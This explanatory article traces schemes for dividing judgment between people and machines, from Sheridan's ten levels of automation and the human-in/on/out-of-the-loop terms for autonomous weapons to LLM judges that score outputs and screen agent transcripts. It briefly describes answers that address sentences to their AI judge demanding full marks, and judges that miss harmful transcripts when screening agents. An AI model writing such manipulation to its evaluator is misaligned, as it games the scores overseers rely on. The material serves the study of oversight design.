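# Levels of automation, human-in-the-loop categories and AI evaluation: which judgments may machines make?

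## AI evaluators and the judgments they are asked to make

An AI evaluator is a model, usually a large language model (LLM), that scores, ranks or screens the outputs of another system. Researchers also call it an LLM judge. It may evaluate a chatbot's reply, a translated paragraph, a student's proof or a log of a software agent's actions. Its judgment is a single verdict that someone may act on, such as a score, a preference, a flag or a clearance.

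The use of LLMs to judge generated text has spread quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used an LLM judge. In 2025, 46% did, slightly more than the 43% that asked people to evaluate the text. The survey used language models to read the papers, and a hand check of 110 found that almost all the errors were over-counts, so 46% may be a little high. Only 16% of the 2025 papers compared the LLM's judgments with human ones.

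A wrong verdict by an AI evaluator in a research paper distorts a reported result, but in other settings a verdict can decide which answer a patient reads or which grade a student receives. In those settings, it matters how much of the judging a machine may do and where a person must be involved. Four older schemes for dividing work between people and machines offer answers, though none was designed for AI evaluation. The engineer Thomas Sheridan's levels of automation, from 1978, came out of work on remotely operated undersea robots. The distinction between humans in, on and out of the loop took hold from 2012 in the policy debate about autonomous weapons. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published risk categories for software that serves a medical purpose by itself. The European Union's rules on human oversight, in preparation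 from 2018 and now in its AI Act, are part of how it regulates products on the European market.

### How an AI evaluator works

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole procedure in one line:

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here $x$ is the item being evaluated and $C$ is its context, mostly the prompt. The sign $\oplus$ means that a program joins the two into one text. The language model, $P_{LLM}$, continues that text piece by piece, and the program reads the evaluation, $\mathcal{E}$, from part of the continuation. The model produces a verdict in the same way as it produces any other text, such as an email. A small change in the wording of $C$ can change the verdict even when $x$ stays the same.

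The core of the prompt is usually a rubric, a written statement of what counts as good. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) includes a typical prompt. The prompt describes the model as a fair judge and supplies an instruction, a response to it and a rubric for one criterion. The model must write feedback on one line and then a whole number from 0 to 4 on the next. This fixed format lets an ordinary program pick out the number.

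People write the rubric, or at least approve it, so some human judgment is involved before the machine evaluates anything. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-week study of a university team building a chatbot that advises lecturers on teaching. Teaching experts helped write the criteria, and the team then combined expert review, the developers' own opinions and an LLM judge's scores. The experts tired of the repetitive tasks, and some struggled to design criteria because they knew too little about how such systems behave.

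An evaluator can score a single answer or choose between two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the method. Its prompt for choosing between two answers lists factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and requires a short explanation followed by one of three codes, for A, B or a tie. A third variant adds a reference answer for the model to compare with those it is judging. The guide *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* recommends single scores for fairly objective matters, such as whether a reply breaks a content policy, and paired choices for subjective ones, such as tone.

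The prompt in the 2023 study also includes an instruction to ignore the order of the two answers, but order still affected the verdicts. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Those models are long out of date, and the test was deliberately hard, since people could not always tell the answers apart either. To correct for the effect of order, the researchers ran every comparison twice, once in each order, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

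Combining $x$ and $C$ in one text creates a less obvious weakness, because an answer can then contain sentences addressed to its judge, such as a demand for full marks. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a study of LLM judges used to train other models, added rules against such manipulation to its prompts after seeing it in preliminary experiments.

### The verdict and the action

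The same verdict from an AI evaluator can lead to different actions, depending on where it is used. Suppose the verdict is "reply B is better than reply A". In a public ranking, it moves the model that wrote B up slightly. As a training signal, it makes the model being trained slightly more likely to write replies like B. Constitutional AI, a training method, works partly in this way. A model picks the less harmful of two responses, and its choices become training data. In a filter, the user sees B and never learns that A existed. If A comes from the old version of a product and B from the new one, a few thousand such verdicts may lead a company to release the new version.

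It follows that an evaluator can be good enough for one action and poor for another, even on the same data. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four candidate replies to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores correlated moderately with the reference scores ($r = 0.47$), a figure that many teams would accept. Landesberg then used the scores to pick the best reply to each prompt and measured how much this gained over a random pick:

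$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of best picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

GPT-5 reached 21%, where a perfect judge would reach 100%. Most of the correlation came from agreement about whole prompts. On some prompts all four replies were weak, and both the judge's scores and the reference scores reflected that. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27, and two thirds of the pairs received identical scores. Landesberg gives an example with four replies whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge ties all four, the choice is random and the expected quality is their average, about 0.74, however well it separates easy prompts from hard ones.

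Landesberg notes that the overall correlation can still be the right figure for comparing whole models over many prompts. The exact figure of 21% should be treated with caution, because the study took its reference scores from an existing dataset. The form of the verdict also matters. When GPT-5 chose directly between two replies, recovery on those pairs rose from 21% to 61%, though 500 of the 7,000 pairs were deliberately easy, which inflates both figures.

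Filters raise a different problem, because the two kinds of error have different consequences. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators* describes a test in which GPT-3.5-turbo, an early model, checked summaries against their source articles. It recognised more than 95% of the faithful summaries but caught only 30 to 60% of the unfaithful ones. Someone who uses such verdicts to estimate average quality can correct for the misses, but not someone who uses them to decide which summaries a person should read, because that person will never see the missed ones.

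### Checking a verdict and answering for it

Checking a verdict and answering for it are two human roles that are easy to confuse. The person who checks looks at the case, compares it with the machine's conclusion, and can change the result. The person or organisation that answers for the verdict receives any complaints and takes the blame if it was wrong. A teacher who marks her own class with the help of an AI evaluator does both. A contractor who reviews flagged transcripts for a software company only checks. If the company's agent wipes a customer's database, the customer will hold the company responsible, not the contractor.

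In practice, the person who checks an AI's output is often closely involved in acting on it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that run AI agents and reports that people commonly make the last check on what an agent proposes. In one case, an agent recommends how to fix a failing computer service, and engineers check the recommendation and carry out the fix. Whether they or their employer would be responsible for a bad fix depends on contracts and law, and the software's design does not settle it.

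People sometimes describe a third activity, testing the evaluator, as human oversight, although it changes no individual verdict. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems in which people and agents work together, sets out a careful version in which two reviewers label a sample of cases with the same rubric as the LLM judge, without seeing each other's labels, and a third settles their disagreements. The result is an estimate of how often the judge is right. According to Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, the LLM commonly takes over the rating once its agreement with the experts passes some threshold, and the experts' ratings play no further part. After that, no person checks the LLM's verdicts, but somebody is still responsible for them, perhaps without having thought about it.

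### Six judgments

General talk about "AI evaluation" hides how different the cases are. The following six are specific enough to argue about.

1. *Marking a maths answer against an answer key.* The evaluator receives a question, the correct answer and somebody's attempt, and returns a mark. The key does more work than one might expect. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sum about a customer who buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. Asked directly, GPT-4 gave the correct total of $280. Asked to judge two chatbots' answers, $115 and $295, it declared $295 correct and even wrote out the addition with the wrong total. Over 20 trials on maths questions it accepted a wrong answer 14 times without a reference answer and 3 times with one. Marks for working are harder to give than marks for a final number, since the marker has to notice missing steps and decide on partial credit, as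 *RealMath-Eval* (2026) points out.

2. *Choosing the better of two chatbot replies for a public ranking.* Chatbot Arena, a website that Zheng and colleagues set up, lets visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer. It gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month. Now put an AI evaluator in the visitor's place. There is no answer key, only preference, and on that measure GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Any single verdict hardly moves the ranking.

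3. *Screening agent transcripts for rule violations.* A company's agents complete thousands of tasks a day, and each leaves a transcript of what it read, wrote and did. The evaluator compares every transcript with a list of rules (for instance, never send a payment without approval) and flags the suspicious ones. A person reads the flagged transcripts and no others. Not every rule needs an evaluator: *HAS-Bench* uses ordinary code to test whether an agent respected the limits on protected actions, and keeps its LLM judge for questions that code cannot settle.

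4. *Judging whether a chatbot's medical advice is safe.* Someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines go together, and the evaluator decides whether the reply could do harm. Its verdict might enter a monthly quality report, or it might block the reply before the patient reads it. Agreement with experts is uneven in this area. Kim cites work by Kumar and colleagues on empathic communication, in which agreement between experts and LLMs ran from 0.17 to 0.86 over 21 aspects, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Empathy is not safety, of course, but the spread is a warning against quoting one overall figure for a whole domain.

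5. *Marking a student's exam essay.* The evaluator has a marking scheme, with bands for argument, evidence and expression, but no key, and two competent examiners may differ by several marks. The grade goes on the student's record and may decide a university place. Yang and colleagues offer a hint of where trouble might lie. In the studies that they examined by hand, LLM judges matched people moderately well on overall quality, while the typical correlation for fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower. Those texts came from machines, and students' essays may turn out better or worse.

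6. *Declaring a new model safe enough to release.* A developer has finished training a model and has to decide whether the public gets it. Every other judgment on this list concerns one output or one transcript. This one concerns everything the model will do for anyone who uses it, including in situations that no test covered. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises against ever making an LLM judge the sole arbiter of a high-stakes decision, and few people would hand this one over outright. But the evidence for it may consist of thousands of smaller verdicts that AI evaluators have already delivered, and the person who signs the release may have read hardly any of the cases behind them.

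## 1978 onward: levels and stages of automation

A manager who releases a model based on verdicts she has not read has final authority over the release but little basis for her decision. Sheridan's levels were the first widely used scale for dividing this kind of authority between a person and a computer. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how an operator could control an underwater vehicle from a distance, especially its arms and sensors. They wrote the 188-page report at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under a US Navy contract.

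Divers were then reaching the greatest depths they could work at, and the death rate among commercial divers in the North Sea was alarming. Remote-controlled arms could go deeper, but their operators saw poorly in murky water and received signals late. Nobody knew how to build a robot that could do the work alone. Sheridan's laboratory therefore worked on *supervisory control*, in which a person gives an instruction, a computer carries it out by itself for a short time, and the person checks occasionally, stepping in if necessary.

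An example program for the laboratory's experimental arm removes a nut from a bolt. The arm grips the nut, gives it half a turn and pulls. If the resistance exceeds a set level, the program treats the nut as still attached and the arm repeats these steps. Otherwise the program ends and control returns to the operator, who can also take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick. Even this small program judges whether the nut is free and acts on that judgment before anyone has checked it.

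### The ten levels

The 1978 report contains a table of ten levels of automation. A level describes how far a machine goes from offering options to deciding and acting without telling anyone. The table below restates the levels in plain words, and its right-hand column shows what each one leaves to the person.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a decision once the person has made it | Everything up to that point |
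| 2 | Works out the options | Choosing one and starting the action |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | Choosing, with the alternatives in view |
| 4 | Selects one action | Doing it, or not |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Selects an action, announces it, and carries it out unless the person stops it | Stopping it in time |
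| 7 | Does the whole job, then always reports what it did | Reading the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | Asking |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports only if it decides that the person should know | Nothing, unless the computer reports |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and reports only if it decides to | Nothing, unless the computer reports |

The steps differ in size, and those in the middle change who holds authority. Suppose software in a chemical plant recommends closing a valve. At level 4 it displays the recommendation, and the operator must close the valve herself. At level 5 the software can close the valve, but only after she approves, so the valve stays open if she doesn't respond.

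At level 6, the software tells the operator that it will close the valve and does so unless she objects. If she is away, busy or unsure, she has now in effect agreed rather than refused. Later writers on autonomous weapons would describe her as *on the loop*. Her power to stop the action depends on how long the software waits. Sheridan and Verplank wanted her to have ample time, but the wording that became standard after 2000 allows only a "restricted" time for a veto.

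At level 7 the valve closes and the operator is told afterwards. She can reopen it, which helps if reopening it undoes the harm. At level 8 she is told only if she asks, and she is unlikely to ask unless she suspects something. At level 9 the software also decides whether its action is worth reporting. A program that closes the wrong valve because it has misread the pressure will probably find nothing to report. The same problem arises when an AI evaluator screens agents' transcripts and shows a person only the ones it flags, because a transcript it misreads may not be flagged.

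The original table also had columns listing what the human and the computer each do at every level: who requests the options, who selects one, who approves it, who starts the action and who tells whom. Most people know the levels from a shorter list in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which omits these columns and changes some of the wording. In that list, the computer offers no help at level 1, narrows the options to a few at level 3, and ignores the human at level 10.

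A single ladder mixes several different features, which is easy to overlook without the columns. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many alternatives the person sees, levels 4 to 7 in who starts the action and whether anyone can still prevent it, and levels 7 to 9 only in what the person is told afterwards. A designer might want to combine these features in another way. For example, a machine that lays out all the options with its reasons, acts at once on its own choice and then reports everything would be sensible in some jobs, but it has no obvious place on the list.

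### Four stages, each with its own level

The ten levels cover choosing and acting, but barely cover the work that comes before a choice, such as finding out what is going on. A machine that gathers and interprets all the evidence but leaves the decision to a person is near the bottom of the scale, even if the person knows only what the machine has shown her.

Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A stage of automation is the part of the task that a machine takes over. Each stage has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can have a different level of automation at each stage. The stages follow a simplified account of how people process information, in which they first perceive, then understand, then decide.

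Air traffic controllers, for example, have to notice when two aircraft are going to come too close and then instruct a pilot to turn or change height. The table compares three possible tools for this job.

| Stage | Warning tool | Advisory tool | Automatic tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Automatic: collects positions, speeds and flight plans | The same | The same |
| Analysing it | Automatic: projects the flight paths and marks pairs in danger | The same | The same |
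| Choosing an action | Manual: the controller thinks of an instruction | Level 4: the tool proposes one instruction | Level 6: the tool selects an instruction and allows a short time for a veto |
| Acting | Manual: the controller radios the pilot | Manual: the controller radios the pilot | Automatic: the tool sends the instruction to the cockpit |

On the older scale, the warning tool would hardly count as automation, and the controller has full authority over the choice. But if the tool fails to mark a dangerous pair of aircraft, she may not look at them, or know there is a choice to make, until it is too late.

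The stages also distinguish an AI evaluator's verdict from the action that follows. Scoring a chatbot's reply belongs to the analysis stage, while a program that blocks every reply scoring below 3 automates the choice and the action as well. A company may therefore be right that its evaluator is "only giving a score" even though the whole system also decides and acts.

A designer deciding how far to automate each stage looks first at how the automation would affect the people who work with it. Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use* (2000, online 2010) names four things to examine. The first is mental workload, which should fall but can rise if the operator now also has to watch the machine. The second is *situation awareness*, the operator's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The third is complacency, which is checking too little because the machine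 is usually right. People then tend to accept its output even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. The fourth is loss of skill, as when a controller who has accepted the tool's instructions for five years can no longer work out good ones herself.

These are the primary criteria. The secondary ones include how reliable the automation is, how much harm a wrong decision or action could do, and how easily the new system fits in with others. A designer proposes a level for each stage, considers the likely effects on people, adjusts the levels, and then does the same with the secondary criteria. For the air traffic tool, the harm a collision could do is a strong reason to keep automation low at the choosing stage unless the tool is very reliable, but the gathering stage can stay fully automatic.

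Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens offer this procedure in their 2000 paper as an objective basis for deciding which functions people should automate and how far, but they say the model does not prescribe what should or should not be automated in a particular system. It sets no fixed limit for workload and does not specify how large a gain in speed makes up for a loss of awareness. Two careful designers could therefore apply the model correctly and give the same tool different levels of automation. The model cannot settle whether a machine may grade an exam essay, though it helps identify what to find out first.

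### Experiments on people and failing machines

The primary criteria are claims about people, so experiments can test them. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 people work on a simulated control task that kept changing. They divided the task into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and varied whether the person, the computer or both did each one. In several trials the automation failed and the person had to manage without it.

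People gained most when the computer implemented the actions, but when it failed, those who had lost this part of the task had more trouble recovering. Performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated the options together than when either did so alone. When the computer selected the option, people reported a lower workload and had better situation awareness, although performance improved only slightly. This does not fit the common belief that a person must make the choice herself to stay aware of what is happening.

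Other experiments gave different results, and most of them were small. In 2014 the psychologist Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. They wanted to test whether more automation makes routine work better and easier but leaves people worse off when the automation fails, because they have lost track of the situation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) explain this pattern with the saying that the higher trees are, the harder they fall, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

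The researchers needed a definition of "more automation" that would work for pilots, plant operators and students alike, so they combined levels and stages into a *degree of automation* (the "DOA" of the title). A system has a higher degree if it has a higher level at the same stage, automates a later stage, or does both. This definition ranks systems without measuring how far apart they are, so nobody can use it to say that one system is twice as automated as another.

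The next problem was that few of the experiments reported how large their effects were. The researchers therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment twice, once by degree of automation and once by result, and treated two results as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then measured how well the rankings matched with Kendall's tau. In the version that allows for ties, it is

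$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(n - t_1)(n - t_2)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs of conditions, $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number that they put in opposite orders. $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the numbers of tied pairs in the first and second rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation and only the highest gives a significantly better result than the other two. Of the three pairs, two are in the same order in both rankings and one is tied in the second, so $\tau = 2/\sqrt{3 \times 2} \approx 0.82$.

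The averages over all the experiments with relevant data were as follows.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Main task after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Side task while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
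| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

All five averages have the sign that the tree saying predicts, but they do not all deserve the same confidence. The p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only deviations in the expected direction. Doubling them, as a two-sided test would, leaves only the benefit for routine work below the usual limit of 0.05. The results for awareness were especially mixed, with five experiments finding a loss, four finding no effect and two finding an improvement. Endsley and Kaber's experiment was one of the two that found an improvement, with a tau of +0.60 for awareness and almost zero for recovery after a failure.

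The best-known finding of the meta-analysis comes from six experiments comparing automation that analyses information with automation that chooses an action. In these experiments, the average for routine work rose to +0.68 and the average for recovery fell to −0.90. Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once a machine makes the choice for them. Their explanation is that choosing an action makes people work through the situation, which helps them remember it. They advise keeping people partly involved in choosing and acting if recovery from failure matters.

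This advice has lasted a long time, but the figure of −0.90 rests on only two of the six experiments, the ones that measured how people performed after a breakdown. Tau was −0.82 in one and −1.00 in the other. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The results may well be correct, but two experiments from one group are thin support for a general law about where to keep a human in charge.

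The researchers found no medium level of automation that gave most of the benefit without the harm, although earlier work had suggested one might exist. Each additional step seemed to bring some gain in routine work and some added risk after a failure.

### The dispute over expert operators

In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. An operator with ten years' experience may not respond to automation in the same way as a student who learned a simulated task that morning. There were signs of this within the meta-analysis, where an experiment with air traffic controllers found no relation between the degree of automation and any of the measures.

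Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the predicted trade-offs with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures using a computer system with a manual version and three degrees of automation. Situation awareness increased with more automation, contrary to the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and on performance during a failure did not appear. They concluded that designers of complex systems should be cautious about rules from simple laboratory tasks.

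Wickens and colleagues replied with several objections. The most important is that the simulated failure was in the plant, where a pressure relief valve did not close, while the computer system that helped the crews kept working. The tree saying is about a helper that breaks down or gives bad advice. A good helper should make a stuck valve easier to handle, so a crew that copes well with the valve has not shown that it could cope without the helper, or with one that recommends the wrong step.

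The same distinction applies to AI evaluators. Suppose a company wants to know whether its reviewers would notice a dangerous reply from its chatbot. If it tests them on dangerous replies that the evaluator has correctly flagged, it learns how they handle the chatbot's failures, but not how they respond when the evaluator also fails by marking a dangerous reply as safe.

Wickens and colleagues also doubted the measure of awareness. After each scenario, the operators had to say which plant readings had been important and which had not. Somebody who knows the plant well could answer correctly without having noticed that a particular valve was open at a given moment. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the gain with the loss. Each condition had eight crews, which may have been too few to reveal a real effect.

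The operators' own reports in the study support the other side. They said they had more trouble staying involved as the degree of automation rose. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because the performance measures showed no such trouble. Wickens and colleagues thought it deserved more weight because the questions put to the operators addressed the disputed point most directly. People can misjudge their own work, but experienced operators may notice that they are close to losing track of what is happening before their results show it.

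In their reply, Jamieson and Skraaning defended the value of a null result. They argued that if the harm from automation were as large and general as proponents of the effect believe, it should be visible in realistic work, and they suspected that it is trivially small outside the laboratory. In 2024 they also argued that researchers had concentrated on isolated faults that appear for no visible reason and had neglected failures in which the automation works as designed but receives false information. For example, a faulty sensor on an airliner can trigger an automatic function that is working correctly.

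The nuclear study is good evidence that the laboratory pattern does not appear everywhere that automation increases. However, the automation itself never failed in that study, so the results are poor evidence about what happens when it does. Wickens and colleagues themselves say the question is still open for complex real work.

Both camps face another limitation, because most experiments show people several failures in one session, and people generally get better at noticing failures after the first. In daily work, a reliable system may run for months before it makes a serious mistake. The recovery measure in the meta-analysis also concerned complete breakdowns, after which participants knew they had to work without the machine. An AI evaluator seldom breaks down this way. It keeps producing verdicts in the same confident format, and the person has to notice that one of them is wrong. The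 experiments closest to this situation counted how often people followed incorrect advice or missed a problem the machine had not flagged. The meta-analysis included such errors under situation awareness, where its results were mixed.

### Objections to thinking in levels

Other critics object to the scale itself. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, considered whether levels of autonomy could guide the development of unmanned systems, and concluded that they had been "unproductive" for this purpose (quoted in Shneiderman 2020, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*). The board objected that levels draw attention to the machine, when every autonomous system is a joint effort of machines and people. People set the system's goals, interpret its reports and deal with whatever it cannot handle. A system may also need to work quite differently from one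 phase of a mission to the next, so no single level describes it.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich turned this complaint into a method in 2017. They ask what the person and the machine need from each other during a task, rather than which of them performs it. The person may need to see what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it. The machine may need similar things from her, such as a signal that she is busy.

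The levels don't capture how much a system helps a person check its judgments. Two imaginary evaluators might each propose a mark for a student's essay, which a teacher must approve before it counts. Both are at level 5. The first shows only the mark and a button to approve it. The second also shows which passages led to the mark, which criterion was hard to apply, and what mark it would have given on a more generous reading of a doubtful paragraph. A teacher has a much better chance of catching a mistake with the second.

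Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects that a ladder from full human control to full automation implies that more of one means less of the other. He blames this assumption for much bad design and admits that he repeated it in his own writing. He proposes two separate scales, one for automation and one for human control. An airbag is high on automation and low on control, since nobody has time to approve its deployment. Playing the piano is the reverse, and people enjoy it for that reason. A mousetrap is low on both. Shneiderman wants designers of systems for complex tasks to aim for high levels of both, so that a machine does a great deal and a person still directs it. One of his examples is surgical robots that allow a surgeon to make finer cuts.

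He also warns against going too far on either scale. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system that relied on a single sensor, and the pilots' manual did not mention the system. Too much human control can be deadly as well, which is why an interlock prevents pilots from reversing jet engine thrust before the aircraft is on the ground.

Shneiderman's two scales measure something different from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, which concern who has the last word on a particular decision. A team that writes its evaluator's rubric, sets the threshold for a warning, and can cancel and rerun ten thousand verdicts in an afternoon has a great deal of control over the system. An individual verdict may still reach a student before anyone has looked at it, and if it is wrong, the team's ability to change the rubric does little for that student.

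Shneiderman's complaint that the levels make full automation the goal also applies more to how people read the table than to the table itself, which contains no recommendation to move up from one level to the next. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". They nevertheless became the model for later scales such as the six levels for self-driving cars, where the highest level does look like the goal.

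### What defenders of the levels reply

David Kaber, Endsley's co-author in 1999, later raised doubts about the levels, partly because individual experiments had produced inconsistent results. Jamieson and Skraaning went further in their response, doubting that experimental data could ever predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex system, because nobody can foresee such a system's behavior from its parts. They preferred to study complex work directly and draw design principles from it. They thought the levels faced "a crisis of confidence" that Kaber's proposals could not resolve.

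Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the approach against some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. He argued that one can simplify or elaborate the model as needed and still keep the central trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failure. Researchers still treat that trade-off as established. For example, Johnson (2025), in a conference paper on industrial work, cites the 2014 meta-analysis for it without mentioning the nuclear study there.

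The best argument for the levels is probably more modest than this. A designer who has to choose between level 5 and level 6 must decide what happens if nobody answers, which a vague promise of "human oversight" leaves open. Analyzing what people and machines need from each other takes far more work and does not replace that decision. A team can do both, first choosing the level and then checking whether the person at that level has the information and time to do her part. This may be one reason researchers have since adapted the levels to AI evaluators that judge search results.

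The stages also answer part of the criticism, because they allow a system to be automatic in one respect and manual in another, but they make systems harder to compare. Onnasch and her colleagues acknowledged that they could not rank a system with a high level at an early stage against one with a low level at a later stage, though none of their 18 experiments required this. Comparing AI evaluators does require it. Suppose one evaluator removes half of the transcripts before a person sees any, and offers no opinion on the rest. Another shows her every transcript and suggests a verdict on each. The first has more automation in gathering information, and the second has more in choosing. The model has no common scale for comparing how much of the judging each leaves to the machine.

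## 2012 onward: humans in, on and out of the loop

The debate about autonomous weapons produced a much coarser scale, with three positions instead of ten levels and no division of a task into stages. The scale classifies weapons only by whether they wait for a person's command, fire unless a person stops them, or fire with nobody in a position to stop them.

The terms are older than that debate. The loop is the cycle in which someone observes a situation, decides, acts, then observes the result. Engineers who studied pilots had long called a person "out of the loop" when automation left them little part in this cycle. In 2009 the US Air Force predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop" instead of in it, monitoring the execution of certain decisions.

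Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, quoted that prediction as a sign of where armies were heading. It gave the three categories their best-known definitions:

- A *human-in-the-loop* weapon can select targets and use force only with a human command.
- A *human-on-the-loop* weapon can select targets and use force while an operator oversees it and can override it.
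- A *human-out-of-the-loop* weapon can do both without any human input.

The organisation wanted states to ban "fully autonomous weapons", by which it meant every out-of-the-loop weapon and any on-the-loop weapon whose operator supervises it so little that she might as well be absent. It argued that a soldier has to understand what another person intends to tell a frightened civilian from an attacker, and that a robot could not do this. It also argued that if a robot attacked the wrong people, it would arguably be unfair to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable, and nobody could punish the robot. From the beginning, then, the person in the loop was there both to catch mistakes and to answer for them.

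### The Pentagon's test of human judgment

Two days after that report appeared, the United States issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The directive and its revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sort weapons mainly by who selects the target. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the directive's terms do not correspond exactly to the loop categories, so the table gives the closest matches.

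| Loop category | Closest category in the directive | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous: attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected | Includes some homing missiles that lock on to the target after launch |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous ("human-supervised" in 2012): an operator can end an attack before it does unacceptable damage | Counts as a kind of autonomous weapon |
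| Out of the loop | Autonomous: once active, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator | Wider, because it includes the supervised kind |

The directive's categories determine how much review a new weapon needs. An autonomous weapon normally requires the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces start to use it, though the deputy secretary can waive this if there is an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against very fast or very heavy attacks by missiles or other incoming objects.

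The design of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgment well before the weapon fires. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to attack warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea for one hour. She has judged the kind of target, the place and the time, although she will not approve each attack. Reviewers must verify that the weapon can keep to the time and area she intended and that, if it cannot, it will stop the attack or get more input from an operator.

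An unsupervised weapon could therefore pass the test, and a weapon whose operator approves every shot could fail it, for example because she cannot understand the display. Human Rights Watch (2013) missed this in a news release that described the directive as requiring a human "in-the-loop" for the time being. The directive already allowed supervised defensive weapons, which are on the loop by the organisation's own definition.

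The word "appropriate" makes the test flexible but vague. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, the US government explained that no single level of judgment suits every situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington research institute, noted that changing the phrase would have been very significant because it had been central to the US position in the UN talks. An official quoted anonymously by the Department of Defense called the whole revision "a clarification, not a major change".

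A larger change may be under way. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, so the department has either replaced the 2023 text or is due to do so. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths if the update shortened testing or limited the human judgment that commanders and operators can exercise. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions rather than starting again, at a time when people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

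The loop terms now also appear in the US military doctrine on choosing targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which is based on Bloomberg's reading of the text, the version approved in April 2026 describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions. It also describes later systems in which AI would initiate actions "with human monitoring", and says the speed of future warfare may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". These statements can both be true, since the official was describing present systems and the doctrine was describing future ones, but people could still disagree about which decisions are critical.

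### Civilian policy and the human in command

In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, 52 experts appointed by the European Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group listed three ways to achieve human oversight. A human *in the loop* can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group considered neither possible nor desirable in many cases. A human *on the loop* can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. A human *in command* oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

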